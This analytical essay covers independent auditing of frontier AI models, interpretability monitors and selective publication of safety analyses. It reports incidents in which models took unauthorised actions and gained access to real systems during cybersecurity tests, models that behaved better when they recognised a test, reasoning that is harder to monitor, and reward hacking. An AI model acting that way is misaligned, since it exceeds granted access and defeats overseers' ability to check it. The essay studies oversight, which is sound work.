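The UK's AI Security Institute has no commercial stake in its results, but it depends on developers to let it test their models before release. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get to test new models from either company, making this Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

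In a written answer to the House of Commons on 3 December, a Foreign Office minister said that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The answer doesn't name the models. Both accounts could be true, since the institute could still be testing leading models while developers withhold some of them.

A month before the first reported refusal, the institute had published unfavourable findings about an Anthropic model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a series of unauthorised actions that Claude Mythos 5 took on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. No public evidence links the institute's report to the refusal, but an institute that needs an invitation to test models has a reason to be careful about how it describes the results.

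Amodei proposed on 12 September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, by Krywko, quotes critics of the arrangement. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, objected to any right to redact and warned that auditors who go for drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also said that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them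 as none. That makes the problem harder to solve, since talking to staff could also make auditors sympathetic to them.

The auditor's identity may also affect how the model behaves. Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company, although the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so an embedded auditor would have trouble noticing the effect from the outputs.

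OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's offer. In November, OpenAI announced Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but judges that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Transluce's part is a six-week pilot at OpenAI's offices. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will examine how well the company's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring instead of doing the task properly. This is more demanding than an audit that only confirms OpenAI ran its evaluations.

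Such negotiated terms are normal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually grant deeper access through individual contracts that the public rarely sees. It adds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Readers of the published version may be unable to tell whether the developer softened or withheld a bad finding.

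### Internal evidence in system cards and incident reports

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it and what problems they found. Anthropic provides some of the clearest examples of internal evidence gathered before a release.

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it measured a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour, but the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition and repeated the tests, the rate rose to roughly 8%, according to Google DeepMind. Nanda says the case influenced the team's change of direction.

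The result exposed a problem that the ordinary tests had missed. It was also partly reassuring, since the model still behaved well about 92% of the time. If the suppression was incomplete and the model still represented some runs as possible tests, it might misbehave more often in real use. But tampering with a model's activity can make it behave oddly for unrelated reasons, so the 8% misbehavior rate is more informative if pushing the activity equally hard in random directions does not cause similar misbehavior.

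The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release also revealed problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model had unspoken suspicions of being tested, and they traced its stray answers in Russian to faulty training data. Anthropic then released both models.

Incident reports use internal evidence after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. It attributed these and the UK institute's incident to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has put a lot of work into investigations like these, which often depend on working out what a model was "thinking"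 when it acted.

Anthropic had already described both faults in earlier system cards. The models were deliberately run without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the incidents do not show how the products would behave with safeguards on. But they are a reason not to treat a frank system card as evidence that the developer has a problem under control.

No public case seems to show internal evidence delaying or stopping a release. The nearest candidate is Anthropic's announcement on 30 November 2026 that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, but Amodei said no specific incident or concern prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic and OpenAI had also slowed some training after the summer's incidents, but they did so in response to the models' behaviour. This fits Redwood Research's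 prediction that decision-makers will act on behaviour they can understand.

The lack of a public case in which internal findings stopped a release is weak evidence that such findings never matter. A company may hold a model back without announcing it, and a developer who can fix a fault before release does not need to cancel the release. Tracing the Russian answers to bad training data was useful even though the release went ahead.

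The published cases also count against the simplest safety-washing charge, since a company that only wanted its model to look safe would be unlikely to publish evidence that the model behaves worse when it doesn't recognise a test. Exaggeration is more likely in summaries for the public. Anthropic describes its interpretability techniques as "making it easier to detect unsafe behavior or dishonest reasoning". That is true, but few readers would guess that agents with one of these techniques found a hidden motive in only 12–15% of attempts.

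### Two laboratories change direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical safety work. Neel Nanda had already said in an interview that summer, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, that he saw no realistic prospect of interpretability providing the robust guarantees some people want.

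Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. It had aimed to break models into interpretable components and describe how they work together. Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially catching misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of bad behaviour.

One reason is that developers may be losing an easier way to monitor models, which is to read their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to inspect models' activations directly.

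These changes weaken the worry about ritual in one respect. Neither team now focuses on fully explaining a model, which would be needed to certify that it has no hidden objective. A monitor also has a detection rate that someone can measure and publish, whereas it is hard to say what would count as failure for a circuit diagram.

If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, developers may come to rely on internal monitors to justify a release, and a monitor that raises no alarms will then be worth a lot of money. Lindsey also lists "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment" among the reasons for the new agenda. Anthropic's interpretability team will therefore help investigate its employer's accidents and explain them to the public. It may do both honestly, but it is an interested party.

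*The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a different objection. It argues that if researchers judge every method by whether it beats a simple baseline, the methods that do will survive whether or not they help anyone understand the model. It says natural language autoencoders fail on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the tool can invent thoughts the model never had. A sceptic commenting on Google DeepMind's post doubts that anyone could have predicted the practical benefits of Newton's or Darwin's work.

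These are fair reasons to continue some long-term research, but they matter less for assurance, because a monitor with a known failure rate is useful even if nobody fully understands it. The bigger loss is that fewer people at the leading companies are now working on how to tell whether a model is free of hidden objectives, which regulators are starting to ask.

### Would a developer bother with circuits?

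The incentive gradient that Seth and Sankarapu describe seems to lead to a different future from the one the critics fear. Its three pressures (speed, competition between countries and the convenience of simple measures) have separate causes and nobody coordinates them, but all three favour behavioural tests over mechanistic evidence. Once a regulator accepts behavioural tests, the next law is likely to copy the standard, and developers have even less reason to produce anything else. They present this loop as a reason to expect the pattern to continue, but do not claim to have proved that the loop causes the pattern.

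Their examples vary in strength. SB 1047 would have required third-party safety checks and a way to shut models down. California dropped both requirements when it wrote SB 53, which is a real loss of verification. They also point out that Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and that the theme of the international AI summits moved from "Safety" in 2023 to "Impact" in 2026. A change of name is much weaker evidence because it doesn't establish what an institute tests.

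The cost pressures that lead developers to prefer behavioural tests also turn interpretability into a compliance ritual as soon as somebody requires internal evidence. Suppose a set of behavioural tests costs a developer $1 million, a thin circuit report $100,000 and a thorough internal investigation $20 million. If the regulator accepts behavioural tests, the developer will buy only those. If the regulator also demands "evidence about internals", the developer will add the thin report. It will pay for the thorough investigation only if the regulator would reject the thin report, or if it wants the findings for its own purposes.

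The incentive gradient describes current practice fairly well, and the worry about compliance rituals is a forecast of what the same incentives would produce under a vague mandate. The two would conflict only if developers began filing superficial circuit reports that no regulator, customer or investor had any use for.

Neither account explains why companies already spend money on interpretability that no law requires. They do so partly because they sometimes need accurate explanations. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire after its AI had caused security breaches, and a false explanation would not have helped its engineers prevent the next one. Bordt and colleagues call this kind of situation a cooperative context, which does not include filing to a regulator.

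Investors may also reward visible caution. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after they began trading. A share price can move for many reasons on a single day, and delaying a model is an expensive way to impress investors. But if investors do reward signs of safety, publishing a polished circuit report would be a much cheaper way for a company to provide one.

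### The best of three analyses

A developer can mislead readers with honest analyses by choosing which one to publish. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.80 chance that a system is safe. An internal analysis gives a favourable result 95% of the time if the system is safe and 60% of the time if it is unsafe. These numbers are invented, but after a single favourable report the reader should believe that the system is safe with probability

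(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.76 / 0.88 ≈ 0.86

Now suppose the developer commissions three independent analyses and publishes only the best. A safe system will get at least one favourable result with probability 1 − 0.05³, or more than 99.9%. An unsafe one will get at least one with probability 1 − 0.40³, or 93.6%. The published report would look the same as before, but the reader's belief should now be

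(0.80 × 0.9999) / (0.80 × 0.9999 + 0.20 × 0.936) ≈ 0.81

| What the developer does | Effect on the odds of safety | Belief that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes nothing, as a matter of policy | × 1 | 0.80 |
| Runs one analysis, which is favourable, and publishes it | × 1.58 | 0.86 |
| Runs three and publishes the best, which is favourable | × 1.07 | 0.81 |
| Runs three and publishes all of them, and all are favourable | × 3.97 | 0.94 |
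| Runs three and publishes all of them, and one is unfavourable | × 0.31 | 0.56 |

In the last row, a developer with two good results and one bad one could publish only one of the good ones. A reader who took it for the only analysis would arrive at 0.86, rather than the 0.56 they would reach after seeing all three.

With ten independent analyses, even an unsafe system would almost always get a favourable one, and the published report would leave belief at 0.80. But real analyses of one model are rarely independent. If all three analyses always gave the same result, choosing the best would make no difference and 0.86 would be correct. In Mahale's study, most pairs of analyses led to different statements, which suggests that a developer would have varied results to choose from.

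Readers seldom know how many analyses a developer ran. If one and three seem equally likely, a reader's confidence after a favourable report should be about 0.84. This uncertainty also hurts honest developers, because readers must discount a report even when it describes the only analysis run.

### Remedies

The developer could register the behaviour, prompts, method and threshold with an outside body before running the analysis. This would remove the choice between results and restore the 0.86. Mahale's study followed a similar rule. The case for such rules, according to Cotra (2026) in *Science and speculation*, is that outsiders can check whether researchers followed a rule such as preregistration more easily than they can verify researchers' personal virtue.

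A developer could cheat by running private trials first and registering only the analysis that worked. An outside body could make this harder by supplying prompts the developer has never seen, or by examining the developer's computing records. But registration can't improve a weak test. If unsafe systems pass 60% of the time, one favourable result raises a reader's belief that the system is safe only to 0.86, even if the analysis was perfectly registered. If they passed 20% of the time, the same result would raise it to 0.95.

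Publishing every result would let readers see the unfavourable analysis in the last row of the table. The developer would still have to define what counts as an analysis, because nobody could read thousands of runs with slightly different settings. Some results might also help attackers or competitors.

*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an extreme version of openness from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the group's plan for an agreement between the United States and China, roughly speaking, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment they can run. That would end selective publication, since anyone could repeat any unpublished analysis. It would also require companies and governments to give up almost all their secrets, so for now it is more useful as an ideal than as a rule for filing circuit reports.

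A more modest rule would let a company redact secrets but require it to list every analysis and state whether the result was favourable. Edwards warns that redaction decisions will be political and commercial, so someone other than the developer should make them.

A developer that can choose its auditor can hire the one most likely to produce a favourable analysis. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts to prevent this, along with disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients, and for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

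Assigning auditors at random worked in Gujarat, but it is harder when only a handful of organisations are qualified. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team, which few outside groups could supply. A body that oversees auditors might help most by planting flaws in copies of models and publishing how many each auditor found.

**Assurance levels.** Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, so that readers can tell a light audit from a thorough one:

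- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. They recommend it as a starting point for the most capable AI generally.
- AAL-2 requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's word and a look at the company as a whole. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

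The levels would stop a company from presenting a short review as a full investigation. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding is valid and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. That would help with findings about circuits, since an update to the weights can change the mechanism the auditor examined.

However, an assurance level describes how far the auditor had to trust the company, not how likely the auditor's methods were to detect a hidden objective. An auditor could have complete access, find no deception by the company, and still use a tool that misses 85% of hidden motives. A report would need to state both the assurance level and the chance of detection. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research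 and Transluce, which would gain work from the proposals, but these contributors also know better than most people how developers restrict access.

### Few settled claims to audit

All four remedies work best when there is a definite claim to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes that AI companies' claims about the risk of humans losing control of AI systems are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about this risk. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training only taught the models to do well on them.

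A company that reports only that its interpretability team "found no signs of dangerous hidden goals" gives an auditor little to disprove. It could instead make a testable claim, such as that its monitor flags at least 90% of copies of its model trained to sabotage code and no more than 1% of copies without that training. An auditor could then make new copies of both kinds and try to disprove the claim.

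Cotra therefore wants outside groups to spend less effort on verifying companies' existing claims and more on producing evidence. They would form hypotheses about the risks, investigate them in several ways and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Other companies could then test whether a method worked for them, and outside scientists could dispute the conclusions. Everyone could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from a friendly evaluator. Cotra's example is METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, for which METR published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Cotra says a careful reader is still almost as well placed as METR to interpret the evidence.

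Brundage and colleagues would have auditors start now, verifying companies' claims and evaluating their practices against outside standards, and improve the standards as they go. This is compatible with Cotra's approach for narrow claims, such as a monitor's detection rate. The two approaches conflict over a claim like "this model has no hidden objective", which nobody yet knows how to test. On Cotra's view, an official verdict on that claim would be premature, however independent the auditor was. The drawback of Cotra's approach is that an open-ended investigation may not produce an answer before a regulator has to approve or reject a model.
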